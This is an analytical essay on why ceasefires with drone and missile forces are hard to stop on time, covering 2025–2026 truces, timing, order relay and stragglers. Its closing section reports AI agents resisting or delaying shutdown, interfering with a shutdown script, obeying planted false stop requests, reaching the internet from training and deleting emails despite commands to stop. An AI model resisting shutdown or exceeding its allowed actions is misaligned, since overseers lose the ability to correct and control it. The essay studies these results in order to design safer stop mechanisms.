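The same kind of dispute returned on 11 October 2026, when Trump announced an "energy ceasefire" between Russia and Ukraine. Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop hitting Russian refineries because he blamed those attacks for the high price of diesel. President Volodymyr Zelensky replied that a truce had to include the power grid (Doluda, 2026, *Kyiv stopped attacking Russia's oil refineries, Moscow continues pounding Ukraine's energy grid*). Ukraine has only one refinery, which Russian strikes had badly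 damaged long before, so a truce limited to refineries would have protected almost nothing on the Ukrainian side, even though its terms were the same for both countries.

Ukraine's forces nevertheless changed their targets very quickly. Zelensky said on the evening of the announcement that they had received the appropriate orders. According to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Refinery Strikes Pause After Trump Ceasefire Announcement* (2026), Russia's defence ministry reported intercepting 151 Ukrainian drones that night, but neither local authorities nor independent media reported a new strike on a refinery. This is good evidence that a large drone force can drop one category of target overnight while the rest of its campaign continues. However, it is evidence about human planners, who chose the targets and could simply choose others.

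In a more automated force, someone would remove "energy" from a target list, and the result would depend on how the software labels each site. On 9 November 2026 a drone set fire to the Kirishi refinery near Saint Petersburg, which, according to Ukraine, supplies Russia's armed forces. *Russia and Ukraine keep ignoring Donald Trump* (Cook, 2026) recounts that Ukraine's military also said it had hit a plant linked to the fuel for Iskander ballistic missiles. Lawyers could argue for days about whether either site counts as "energy", but the software must have a label for each before the drone takes off. The parties would therefore do better to exchange a list of named sites with coordinates than to rely on the category.

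A narrow ban also makes compliance harder to see. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said on 15 October that Russia had not perceived any halt in Ukrainian attacks, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Ukraine Hits Russian Oil Refinery as Zelensky Says He’s ‘Done’*. Peskov had an interest in denying a halt, but a country that has just shot down 151 drones cannot easily tell whether any were heading for a refinery, whereas it would notice if no drones came.

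Reconnaissance flights are harder to decide about than strikes. Drones over the front find targets for other weapons, so each side has reason to treat an enemy camera drone as the start of an attack. But both sides also use drones to check that the enemy is not massing for an offensive, and a side that suddenly loses that view may become more nervous. In July 2020 Ukraine, Russia and the separatists in the Donbas agreed to ban reconnaissance operations and all flights by their own aircraft, including drones. Monitors recorded far fewer violations in the following weeks, but the agreement also tightened the rules on shooting, so the flight ban may explain only part of the drop.

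A ban on all flights is easier to check than a ban on armed ones, because armed and unarmed drones can look identical on radar. Naming the banned weapon types does not help much either. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* observes that better guidance, propulsion and payloads are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles. A clause that bans "missiles" without mentioning drones would therefore invite disputes about whether it covers one-way attack drones. It is probably safer to define the ban by place and range, for instance by barring all uncrewed aircraft from a strip as wide as the range of the longest-range front-line drones and letting each side fly freely behind it.

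The list should also include jamming, because a side that jams enemy radio until the last minute may prevent the enemy's drones from receiving their own stop order, and those drones will then go on attacking the side that jammed them. But jamming is also one of the cheapest ways to bring down a stray drone, and few governments would give it up entirely. The parties could instead name a few frequencies for stop orders and ban jamming on those from the moment they sign, because the order has to get through in the hours before the ceasefire takes effect. Either side could use the protected frequencies to control an attack, so the protection would have to lapse if that happened.

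Mine-laying needs its own clause because a drone can drop a mine on a road an hour before a noon ceasefire, and the mine may kill somebody a week later. A ban on attacks from noon would not clearly cover that mine, and would leave both armies free to spend the last morning mining each other's supply routes. It makes more sense for a ban on laying mines to begin at signature.

Ceasefire texts have usually left out cyber operations. Sean Kane and Govinda Clayton argued in *Cyber Ceasefires* (2021) that mediators should consider including restraints on them. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) has developed the related idea of a "digital ceasefire", which would forbid cyberattacks and internet shutdowns and commit the parties to keeping the population connected during and after the fighting. The Forum concedes that negotiators under pressure are unlikely to take on another technically complex subject,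 and that people closest to the fighting put stopping the bombing first.

That objection has less force when machines do much of the fighting. A hacker who breaks into a command network might block a stop order, or send a false one that disables an army just before an attack. Negotiators could forbid interference with the networks that carry orders to the weapons without regulating every kind of hacking. Even so, states would be reluctant to promise this, because the hidden access that lets a spy read a network often also lets the spy damage it, and they would not want to lose the intelligence. Tracing an attack to its source is also slow, and many hackers work outside any army.

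The ceasefire between India and Pakistan on 10 May 2025 covered firing and military action on land, in the air and at sea, but did not mention computers. Two days later, cyber police in the Indian state of Maharashtra said attacks on Indian websites had fallen but not stopped, and were coming from several countries besides Pakistan. The attacks did not clearly breach the ceasefire, since neither government had promised to prevent them.

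Movement and resupply come last because no agreement can ban them altogether. Soldiers at the front still need food and medical care during a ceasefire. PILPG's *Ukraine Drafting Notes* lists issues for negotiation, including how to separate the forces, for example with a buffer zone, and on what timetable. The Korean Armistice of 1953 banned reinforcement with new weapons but let each side replace worn-out ones piece for piece with weapons of the same type and effectiveness. In 1957 the United States announced that it would no longer observe that limit and accused North Korea of having broken it first.

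A piece-for-piece rule would work even less well for drones, because an army can make its whole stock more effective by sending out new software, without replacing any drones. A resupply clause for an automated force would therefore have to say whether the parties may update targeting software during the ceasefire. A complete ban would be unwise, since a force might need to fix a fault that makes its drones ignore the new boundary. The parties could allow such fixes and require notice of them, although neither side could easily check what the other's update contained.

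### Choosing the moment

An order to stop can take effect at once, at a fixed hour, in stages, or when the other side meets a condition.

An order to stop immediately should save the most lives, and it leaves no time for a last attack. But units receive the order at different times, as the dispute over Manila showed. The first to stop are exposed to enemies who have not yet received it, and nobody can say afterwards whether a particular shot broke the agreement.

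Trump declared that the energy ceasefire of October 2026 had taken immediate effect. Kyiv had not known about it, and Zelensky answered that if Trump had negotiated it with Putin, "please tell us when the ceasefire begins", as Doluda reports. That evening Russian forces hit a power plant in Kharkiv, after the announcement according to a Ukrainian official. It was unclear whether the strike was a violation, because nobody had agreed on a starting time and the Kremlin would neither confirm nor deny that Russia had accepted a ceasefire at all.

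A fixed hour removes much of this uncertainty. PILPG offers a clause with blanks for the hour and date, and an option for the parties to postpone the start by a limited number of days. The delegates in Korea signed at 10 am on 27 July 1953 and ordered the shooting to end at 10 pm. A drone can also store a fixed hour in its memory, so it needs no signal at that time. Even a cheap quartz clock drifts by only a second or two a day.

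The text must also name the time zone. Kyiv and Moscow keep the same time in summer but are an hour apart in winter, and Tehran is half an hour ahead of Jerusalem in summer. For a drone, it is safest to write the hour in Coordinated Universal Time, the standard on which all civil clocks are based.

The parties can stage the stop by area, type of weapon or side. This lets them test one step before they take the next, but while only one side has stopped, it has to endure attacks without striking back.

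Making a ceasefire conditional creates a different weakness. In June 2026 Israel and Lebanon agreed on a ceasefire that would depend on the armed group Hezbollah completely ceasing fire and removing its operatives from south of the Litani River. Hezbollah rejected the arrangement, according to AFP's *The 'pilot zones' and the plan for a Lebanon ceasefire*, and demanded a comprehensive ceasefire and an Israeli withdrawal. Anyone with a rocket can prevent such a ceasefire from starting. In an automated force, a sensor that mistook thunder for an explosion might also prevent it, so people, not software, should decide whether the other side has met the condition.

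### The two generals problem

Suppose two sides want to stop at noon, neither wants to stop alone, and they can communicate only over an unreliable radio link. Side A sends the message "we will stop at noon". A cannot be sure that the message arrived, so it waits for a reply. B replies but cannot be sure that A received the reply, so for all B knows, A still intends to fight. A can acknowledge the reply, but however many messages they exchange, the sender of the last one cannot be sure that it arrived.

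Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described it in a 1975 paper on computer networks, and Jim Gray retold it in 1978 as a story about two generals who must attack together but whose messengers may not get through.

If messages can be lost, no exchange of messages can guarantee that both sides make the same decision about stopping. Suppose one could, and consider its last message. The sender cannot tell whether that message arrived, so the sender will stop either way. The receiver must then also stop either way, or the two would sometimes act differently. The last message is therefore unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, until the sides would have to coordinate without communicating at all.

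Ceasefires work anyway, partly because governments need only a very high probability, not certainty. They also work because stopping alone for a few minutes is dangerous but rarely fatal to an army, unlike attacking alone in the story, and because each side can watch and listen for whether the other is still firing.

A fixed time helps most, because a headquarters can then keep repeating the order. If the order is "stop at noon", a message that arrives at 7 am has the same effect as one that arrives at 11 am. Suppose a headquarters sends six copies over a link that loses one message in ten, with each loss independent of the others. The chance that a given drone misses all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In a force of 10,000 drones, the chance that even one misses all six is about 1 per cent. With only three copies, around ten drones would miss the order.

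This arithmetic does not hold under jamming, because copies of the order are then lost together. If 1 per cent of the drones spend the whole morning inside a jammed area, about a hundred drones will receive nothing, whether six copies are sent or sixty. Repetition helps only if some copies are sent at a different time or by a different route, such as a cable or a satellite.

It also matters what a weapon does when it loses communications. A drone programmed to stop at noon only if it receives confirmation will keep fighting if its link breaks, whereas one programmed to stop at noon unless it receives a cancellation will stop. The second rule is much safer for civilians. Commanders may dislike it because an enemy could keep their drones idle by jamming a genuine cancellation. They could reduce that risk by loading the rule only once both governments have publicly confirmed the agreement.

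Each drone should also send back an acknowledgement. It will stop whether or not the acknowledgement arrives, so it needs no confirmation and the endless chain of replies never begins. The headquarters uses the acknowledgements to list the drones it has not heard from. That list will be slightly too long, because some drones will have received the order and lost only the reply, but it is much better than no list.

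### A timetable for noon

For a ceasefire at noon, and weapons that nobody can recall, the last-launch times are as follows.

| Weapon | Distance and speed | Flight time | Last-launch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | Not needed, since the flight time is known | 10 minutes | 11.50 am |
| Cruise missile | 800 km at 800 km/h | 1 hour | 11 am |
| Long-range drone | 900 km at 180 km/h | 5 hours | 7 am |

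These times leave no margin. A headwind of 30 kilometres an hour cuts the drone's ground speed to 150, so the flight takes six hours and the drone has to leave by 6 am. Avoiding air defences might make the route one-fifth longer, which also adds an hour. If the drone can circle while it looks for a target, the distance to the target no longer matters. The owner then has to count back from noon by the longest time the drone can stay in the air, so a drone with twelve hours of fuel has to leave by midnight.

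The timetable also limits how late the parties can sign. If they agree at 10 am to stop at noon, drones with a five-hour flight that left between 7 am and 10 am, before either side had any reason to hold them back, will land between noon and 3 pm. Either the interval between signing and stopping must cover the slowest flight, or the parties must agree not to treat late arrivals from earlier launches as breaches, for instance if the owner reports how many weapons are still in the air and roughly where.

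### The incentive to attack before the deadline

A long interval before a ceasefire takes effect can encourage last-minute attacks, as on the last morning of the First World War and in the last three days of the 2006 Lebanon war. Once both sides know the hour, they know that whatever they destroy or capture before it will stay destroyed or captured, and that the enemy will have little time to respond. If the ceasefire starts at noon and one side's missiles land at 11.59, any reply would arrive after noon and break the ceasefire.

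Automation could make the last attack before a ceasefire much larger. Suppose a force has 5,000 long-range drones, and its crews can launch 200 an hour. If the parties sign at 2 am for a noon ceasefire, and the last-launch time for the drones is 7 am, the crews can send 1,000. Automatic launchers that sent 1,000 an hour could send all 5,000. Planning software could also schedule the drones just before 7 am, the cruise missiles just before 11 and the ballistic missiles just before 11.50, so that everything arrives in the last minute before the ceasefire.

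The argument has limits, because a government that expects the war to resume will want to keep its drones, and one that depends on a mediator may not want to anger it. The 2025 and 2026 cases suggest that pressure from a mediator can matter. Still, each side has a reason to prepare a final attack in case the other launches one, and both may launch for fear of being the only one that did not.

Short notice is one remedy, because parties that agree at 11 am to stop at noon have little time to organise anything. But a force with slow communications may not get the order in time, and drones already in the air will land after the deadline. Short notice therefore suits forces that communicate quickly and fight at short range.

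The parties could also stop in stages. They could ban attacks on cities from the moment of signing, then long-range strikes, and finally attacks along the front line. They could set a ceiling on launches that falls every hour, though this is hard to enforce because neither side can count the other's launches precisely, especially those of small drones.

Freezing launches is the most direct way to discourage a final attack before the deadline. The agreement would forbid launches of long-range weapons from the moment of signing, and the ceasefire would take effect several hours later, giving weapons already in flight time to land. Neither side could then use the hours before the deadline for a final attack without violating the agreement. Satellites can detect the heat of a ballistic missile launch within seconds, so a large violation would be visible.

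The freeze has to start at the same moment for all long-range weapons. If each side only follows the last-launch times in the timetable, a country that relies on slow drones has to stop at 7 am, while one with ballistic missiles can keep firing until 11.50. Ukraine, which does much of its deep striking with drones, would have good reason to refuse such a deal with Russia.

No remedy is effective in the period before signing. Leaders usually know that an agreement is close, and they can order the last attack early. A freeze moves the deadline earlier, to the moment of signing. That moment is harder to predict than a published hour, so a freeze probably shrinks the final attack without preventing it.

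### Six hours' notice for Israel and Iran

Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, mostly with aircraft, missiles and drones, across about a thousand kilometres. At about 1 am Israeli time on 24 June, Trump announced on social media that they had agreed to a ceasefire. The ceasefire would begin in about six hours, once both had completed their "final missions". Iran was to stop first and Israel twelve hours later.

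A slow drone happens to need about six hours to fly from Iran to Israel, so the interval was sensible in that respect. It also left time for last attacks, and both sides made them. Israel said that it struck the centre of Tehran heavily at 3 am and killed hundreds of members of the security forces. Iranian missiles killed four people in Beersheba shortly before the ceasefire. Trump complained to reporters that Israel had dropped an enormous load of bombs as soon as it made the deal.

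The starting hour was unclear as well. Iran's foreign minister had called on Israel to stop by 4 am Tehran time (3.30 am in Israel). The Israeli government treated 7 am as the start for both countries, ignoring the twelve-hour stage in Trump's announcement. Just after 8 am, Trump declared the ceasefire in effect.

Israel reported one Iranian missile at 7.06 am and two more at 10.25. Iran denied firing them. The first missile would have violated the ceasefire under Israel's start time but not under Trump's, which was later. Israel sent aircraft towards Tehran in reply, and after Trump intervened they destroyed one radar site and turned back. The ceasefire then largely held until February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

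This is the clearest recent support for the deadline argument, but it does not show how much of the last night's bombing the deadline caused. Israel had bombed Tehran heavily on earlier days and might have carried out some of the same strikes without any announcement. A freeze on launches from 1 am would have tested this, but it would also have required Israel to agree to call off a raid it evidently wanted to carry out.

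### Eighty-five minutes for India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan gave themselves far less time. On 10 May 2025, after four days of strikes with missiles, drones and aircraft, the Pakistani army's head of operations telephoned his Indian counterpart at 3.35 pm Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing and military action at 5 pm. Because the two officers spoke directly, the two generals problem hardly arose between them. Each still had to get the order to his own troops along a border more than 3,000 kilometres long, including the Line of Control that divides Kashmir.

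Both air forces had attacked air bases that morning, and no strike on that scale seems to have followed the telephone call. The short notice may be part of the reason, although both governments may simply have decided they had done enough.

Even so, people in Srinagar and Jammu heard explosions and saw drones within a few hours. Late that evening India accused Pakistan of repeated violations. Pakistan denied this and accused India in turn. The firing died down overnight.

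Slow weapons probably do not explain what happened. Srinagar is less than 100 kilometres from the Line of Control, and a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers that in about half an hour. A drone that left before 3.35 pm and flew straight to its target would have arrived well before five. The drones of that evening had either waited in the air or, more likely, taken off after the two officers spoke. Some units may not have received the order, or their commanders may have disregarded it. An automated force with a good network would have avoided the first problem, but it would have avoided the second only if nobody could override the order locally.

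### Truces that nobody had agreed

The energy truces of September and October 2026 failed for a more basic reason. On 15 September, hours after Trump first said that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to stop striking energy sites, Ukrainian drones hit the Syzran refinery and Russian drones set fire to two petrol stations in Kyiv. Syzran is roughly 900 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, about five hours' flight for a slow drone, so the drones that hit it may have taken off before the announcement.

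The timing would hardly have mattered, because neither side had given an order to stop. A source familiar with the American talks in Moscow called the announcement an improvisation, according to Meduza's *Trump claimed that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to an energy truce* (2026). The Kremlin said it supported the idea, but it wanted safe passage for its fuel exports and an end to energy sanctions. A side has little reason to accept any date if it expects its attacks to become more valuable, and other sources said Putin did not want such a truce before winter, when strikes on the power system put the most pressure on Ukraine.

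In October, Ukraine stopped attacking refineries for about three days at Washington's request, while Russia kept hitting Ukrainian power plants and substations. Meduza's *‘We’re done’* (2026) quotes Zelensky's announcement that the block was over. Ukrainian drones hit an oil plant in Ryazan, and Zelensky said Kyiv would not stop again unless Moscow did, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine resumes strikes on Russian refineries as Zelensky says ‘we’re done’* (2026).

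The truce had no agreed end either. On 30 October Russia's deputy prime minister for energy, Alexander Novak, said that attacks on refineries had resumed after a lull, with three refineries and a gas-chemical complex hit overnight. Naharnet's *Ukraine has resumed strikes on Russian oil refineries, Russia says* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Ukraine had been observing a second pause. Ukraine then counted 128 Russian attacks on its energy sites between 2 and 8 November, and The Jerusalem Post's *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say* reports heavy Ukrainian strikes in return.

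Ukraine's three-day pause showed that a government can order a partial stop within hours, without a signed text, and reverse it just as fast. A government with an automated force can easily try a pause, since it can stop for a night and resume the next morning if the enemy does not follow. But because it can resume so quickly, the enemy learns very little from one quiet night.

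## Getting the order to every machine

When Ukraine paused its refinery attacks in October 2026, its planners could choose other targets for the next night. Ending all attacks is harder, because the order has to get from the head of government to every weapon, including those already on their way. The evidence comes from the 2026 war in Iran, in which people gave and received the orders, and from tests of AI programs that do computer work, so applying it to a fully automated force is extrapolation.

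### From the head of government to a single drone

The government issues the order, and each recipient authenticates it (checks that it is genuine). Headquarters relay it to the weapon, which carries it out and reports back. Each step can add delay or miss some weapons.

Issuing the order can take longer than sending it. The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 7 April 2026, less than an hour before a deadline Trump had set for much heavier bombing, according to TWZ's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026). Iranian state television broadcast the supreme leader's order to all units about two hours after Trump's announcement, according to a CNN report in Iran International's *Iran's supreme leader orders all military units to cease fire* (2026). Unless a private order had gone out earlier, a crew could have launched a short-range ballistic missile an hour after the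 announcement without disobeying orders, and it would have reached its target within minutes. A government can shorten this step by writing the order before the talks end and leaving only the hour blank.

A drone should be able to authenticate an order in a fraction of a second by checking its digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that anyone with the matching public key can verify. But the drone will reject a genuine order if its key is out of date, perhaps because it was in a crate when the army last changed keys. An enemy who stole the secret key could forge an order that disarmed the whole force.

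Some defences against forgery could also block the real order. *Facultative Swarming* (2026), a paper on robots that switch between central control and coordinating among themselves, describes swarms that reject commands from the centre that look anomalous. A stop order in the middle of an offensive would look anomalous. It would be safer for such a swarm to accept any stop order with a valid signature, however unlikely the order seems, but the army would then have to guard the signing key extremely well.

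Relaying the order took most of the time in 1918. Software relays orders faster, but an army's networks do not all connect. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and that American manufacturers each supply their own control software. Ukraine's Delta system joins many drones and sensors in one network, while the American services are still building separate ones. A force like the American one may have to translate the stop order into dozens of formats, and each translation can fail.

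Small losses at each relay add up. If an order goes through four relays, and each passes it on correctly 99 times in 100, about 4 per cent of the force will never receive it. In a force of 20,000 weapons, that is nearly 800. Also broadcasting the order directly by satellite would reach many of these.

War also destroys the relays. Israel and the United States had spent more than a month damaging the Iranian command system that would have to deliver the ceasefire order. The Israeli military said on 2 April that Iranian commanders had been moving their command centres into vehicles after air strikes put the fixed sites out of use (Iran International, *Israel says it struck IRGC ground forces base, mobile command post*, 2026). Vehicles are harder to find, but they probably also have fewer ways to reach their own units.

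A weapon can receive the order only if its receiver is on. *Facultative Swarming* describes drones that drop the link to their central planner when the battery runs low, and swarms that keep radio silence to avoid detection. Transmitting uses far more power than receiving and gives away a drone's position, so designers can let a silent drone keep its receiver on. A weapon that has lost contact altogether keeps following its last commands, which is how Bosack (2026) defines a lost link in *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems*.

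### Units that act on orders given in advance

Some forces can act without orders from the centre because their commanders have told them beforehand what to do. Iran has developed such a doctrine over two decades, mainly in the Revolutionary Guards. Gulf News' *Mosaic defence doctrine* explains that the doctrine spreads command posts, weapons and units widely so that the country's ability to fight does not depend on one city or leader. Local commanders can make their own battlefield decisions if the central leadership is disrupted or destroyed.

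The war soon showed how this could affect a stop order. On 1 March 2026 an interviewer pressed Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, about attacks on Gulf states, including Oman, which had been mediating between Tehran and Washington. According to Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026), Araghchi replied that what happened in Oman "was not our choice" and that military units were isolated and acting on general instructions given in advance.

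President Masoud Pezeshkian then said that the forces had orders to stop attacking Gulf countries. Dozens of attacks followed, including three attempts on a Saudi oilfield on the morning of 7 March. The National's *Iran's president says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Pezeshkian had the authority to enforce a halt, and described a possible split between the political leaders and a military that had lost its commanders. If there was a split, the units may have received the order and ignored it.

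Firing also continued after the April ceasefire. TWZ reported that Iran had warned it would take time for word to reach its units, and also mentioned an internet blackout. Kuwait reported a wave of drones that day against oil facilities, power plants and desalination plants. At about 1 pm, what one account described as a drone struck a pumping station on Saudi Arabia's main east–west oil pipeline.

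Axios' *Iran ceasefire clouded by confusion, contradictions* (2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, blamed Iran's attacks on poor command and control, with some commanders out of reach. Iran claimed it was retaliating for attacks that the US and Israel had made after the ceasefire announcement, including one on a refinery. An American official denied that either country had hit the refinery.

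Each explanation suited the government that gave it. Hegseth's allowed Washington to treat the ceasefire as intact, and Iran's let it avoid admitting that it had lost control of its forces. The reporting shows that attacks continued after the order, but not that any particular unit fired because the order had not arrived. The reasons may have differed from one launch to the next.

An automated force would rely much more heavily on advance orders, because a drone's stored mission is itself an advance order. An army could make such orders expire. If a launcher loses its authority to fire 24 hours after its last contact with headquarters, one that has been cut off will stop firing within a day even if the stop order never arrives. This puts an upper limit on *t*, the time the order needs, so negotiators can choose an interval long enough to cover it. However, an enemy could disable the launchers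 by cutting their communications for a day, an outcome Iran designed its doctrine to prevent. An army that expects to lose its headquarters early in a war will want a much longer expiry period, and the ceasefire will take longer to become reliable.

### What stopping means for each weapon

The crew or software can stop any weapon before launch by holding fire, but the options after launch depend on what the designers built in.

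American policy covers only part of the problem. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) directs that autonomous weapons should complete their attacks within the time and area their commanders intended, and otherwise break off or ask an operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. These rules address weapons that stray from their commanders' intentions, but a ceasefire also has to stop weapons that are doing what their commanders intended at launch. The directive also excludes mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance by wire. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days. CSIS wants the new version to cover the software that selects targets and directs drones, as well as the drones themselves. A stop order to that software could prevent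 thousands of new attacks at once, but it would not end those already under way.

**Ballistic missiles.** Nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch. Its engine burns for the first part of the flight, and then the missile coasts to the target. Test missiles often carry an explosive charge that safety officers can set off by radio, but armies usually leave this out of the missiles they would use in war, partly because an enemy might learn the signal. Holding fire is therefore the only dependable way to stop, but crews know that a loaded launcher in the open is an easy target if the ceasefire fails.

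**Cruise missiles with a data link.** Newer versions of the American Tomahawk have a satellite link that lets operators send them to another target or make them circle. The British-French Storm Shadow has no such link and cannot be redirected after release. A missile with a link still cannot land, so stopping it means diverting it into the sea or empty ground, or destroying it in the air. A diverted missile may leave an unexploded warhead where it crashes. It may also look like an attack on a new target on the other side's radar, so the side that launched it should announce the diversion.

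Loitering munitions are armed drones that circle over an area until they find a target. Operators can often call off an attack in the last seconds, as with the small American Switchblade, and the drone can then keep circling until its battery runs out. Some larger types can fly home and land. But if hundreds return in the same hour, the air defences on their own side may mistake them for a raid, and landing brings explosives close to the people who have to disarm them. Self-destruction avoids both problems, but it scatters debris, and people below may report the explosion as a strike that broke the ceasefire.

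**Fibre-optic drones.** The pilot can call off the attack through the cable, but flying the drone home is harder because the battery usually lasts only for a one-way trip and the drone can snag on the cable it has laid. The pilot would therefore land or crash the drone in an empty field, leaving a live explosive charge there. The drone's owner should record the location so that the charge can be cleared before a farmer finds it.

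**Drones that finish the attack on their own guidance.** CSIS judges that nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone, though Russia's V2U has come closest, but automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine. The pilot can stop a drone that uses it until the drone locks on. After that, the drone may have no link through which to receive an order. The best remedy is to load the ceasefire's start time before launch and have the drone check its clock before the final dive. If the ceasefire has begun, the drone can climb away and come down in an area its planners marked as empty, though people may have moved there since the map was made.

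**Underwater vehicles.** Radio hardly penetrates seawater, and underwater sound carries messages slowly and over limited distances, so a submerged vehicle usually has to come near the surface at set times to receive orders. If it does so every twelve hours, the order may reach it almost twelve hours late. Going home can then take days. At 5 knots, 500 nautical miles takes 100 hours, and on sonar the vehicle sounds the same as one on its way to attack. Surfacing shows that it isn't attacking but lets the enemy capture it. If it sinks to the seabed instead, it may in effect become a mine. A heavy torpedo is easier to stop while its guidance wire is intact, because the submarine that fired it can shut it down.

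### The last twenty weapons

If 99.9 per cent of a force's 20,000 weapons obey the stop order, 20 will still be operating. A force of that size is plausible. CSIS estimates that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so 20,000 is a few days' supply at most.

| Share of weapons that stop | Stragglers in a force of 20,000 |
|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 200 |
| 99.9 per cent | 20 |
| 99.99 per cent | 2 |
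| 99.999 per cent | 0.2 on average |

A 95 per cent chance of no stragglers requires each weapon to fail no more than about once in 390,000 times. This assumes that weapons fail independently, but they often do not, because one faulty relay can cut off a whole unit. Shared faults increase both the chance that a given ceasefire will have no stragglers and the chance that it will have hundreds.

Governments respond to individual attacks, so a low average does little to reassure them after one. In June 2025, Israel sent aircraft towards Tehran after reporting three Iranian missiles. Bosack, who used to work for the UN Command's armistice commission in Korea, recounts a smaller incident, in which an explosion injured a Thai soldier ten days after Thailand and Cambodia agreed to a truce on 27 December 2025. Cambodia attributed the explosion to a negligent discharge, but it still threatened to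 undo the agreement.

Headquarters can look for stragglers only if every weapon has to report. A sample is not enough, because checking 1,000 of 20,000 weapons would find, on average, only one of 20 stragglers. But a weapon that doesn't report may have been destroyed, may have had its reply jammed, or may still be looking for targets.

Suppose 19,400 weapons confirm that they have stopped and 600 do not. If the army normally loses about 500 a day to enemy fire and crashes, perhaps 100 of the silent ones still work, but nobody knows which. Records can narrow this down, since a small drone with a 40-minute battery that took off three hours ago is no longer flying. Long-range drones take longer to rule out, and weapons that wait on the ground or the seabed may take months. The army could warn the other side where the silent weapons were last seen, though this would reveal some of its losses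 and operating areas.

### Do AI systems stop when told?

The software in today's drones mostly recognises images and steers. CSIS expects the programs that direct whole fleets to make more of the decisions, from detecting a target to choosing the weapon. Some of these programs may be built on the AI models that now write code and operate computers. Researchers have tested whether such models stop when told to, but have published no comparable tests on weapons.

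The best-known early test of whether AI models resist shutdown came from the American group Palisade Research in 2025. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of questions and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would start a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering. Some models did so by interfering with the script, even when told to allow the shutdown.

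In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied the same set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team reported that the model's written reasoning pointed to a misguided attempt to finish the task, and that the resistance vanished when the prompt stated that shutdown took priority. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a sceptical philosophical paper, accepts that some models resist in some situations, but it reads most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models as evidence against widespread resistance. A model that misunderstands its instructions is less frightening than one that deliberately resists them, but it can do just as much damage in the first hour of a ceasefire.

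Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent halt notices to AI agents during a routine check of a server. Two older OpenAI models stopped in none of 40 trials. They never mentioned the notice when it appeared in the server's output, and when it appeared in the conversation they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of trials. An acknowledgement therefore shows only that an order arrived, and headquarters would need a second report from each weapon once it had stopped.

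Munirathinam then put the halt into the ordinary software around the model, which ended the run as soon as the notice appeared. This worked in all 120 trials across six models, compared with 23 per cent when the halt depended on the models' cooperation.

The largest test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models. It inserted a request to stop at one of ten points in recordings of agents at work, then noted whether the model stopped, postponed, refused or asked for a check of the request's signature. Seven models, 150 tasks or work sessions, ten insertion points and six wordings of the request gave 63,000 tests. The models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of the tests on one set of coding tasks, 1.4 per cent on sessions with real developers and 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks.

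In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that the request was genuine. The models' explanations often cited unfinished work. Kimi K3, for example, once verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had completed a fix but not submitted it. In most failures on the two sets of benchmark tasks, the model issued its next command without refusing or asking for a delay.

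Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and others with a false stop request hidden in a file the model had to read. The results for the command-line tasks follow.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped on a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
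| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature to check, models that obeyed more real stop requests also tended to obey more false ones that had been planted. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored few real requests but stopped for most of the false ones, while Qwen never stopped for a false request but ignored almost half of the real ones. This is good evidence for signing stop orders. Signatures sharply reduced failures for most models, although DeepSeek did slightly worse with them on these tasks.

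In a force of 20,000 weapons, a failure rate of 0.8 per cent would leave 160 stragglers, and 3.6 per cent would leave 720. These figures are not forecasts, because the models in the benchmark tests responded to recorded histories with no real work at stake. The tests also measured the response to a single request, whereas a headquarters can repeat an order many times. Most importantly, a weapon's abort function can be a fixed rule that does not use a model.

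*The Law of Stop* (2026), on legal powers to halt AI agents, distinguishes between instructing a model and stopping the program around it. Even a firm instruction is only one of the inputs that affect the model's output, but the program is ordinary software, and its owner can stop it by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical unit, ordered to "defend at all costs", that disregards a recall because it conflicts with that objective. The scenario is an argument rather than a test result, and it applies only if the designers let the software that pursues the objective also decide whether to stop.

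Stopping an agent from outside can still be slow. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the agent had reached the internet from a training environment. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, reported that an agent kept trying to delete her emails despite repeated commands to stop. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she had to shut it down on the computer that hosted it.

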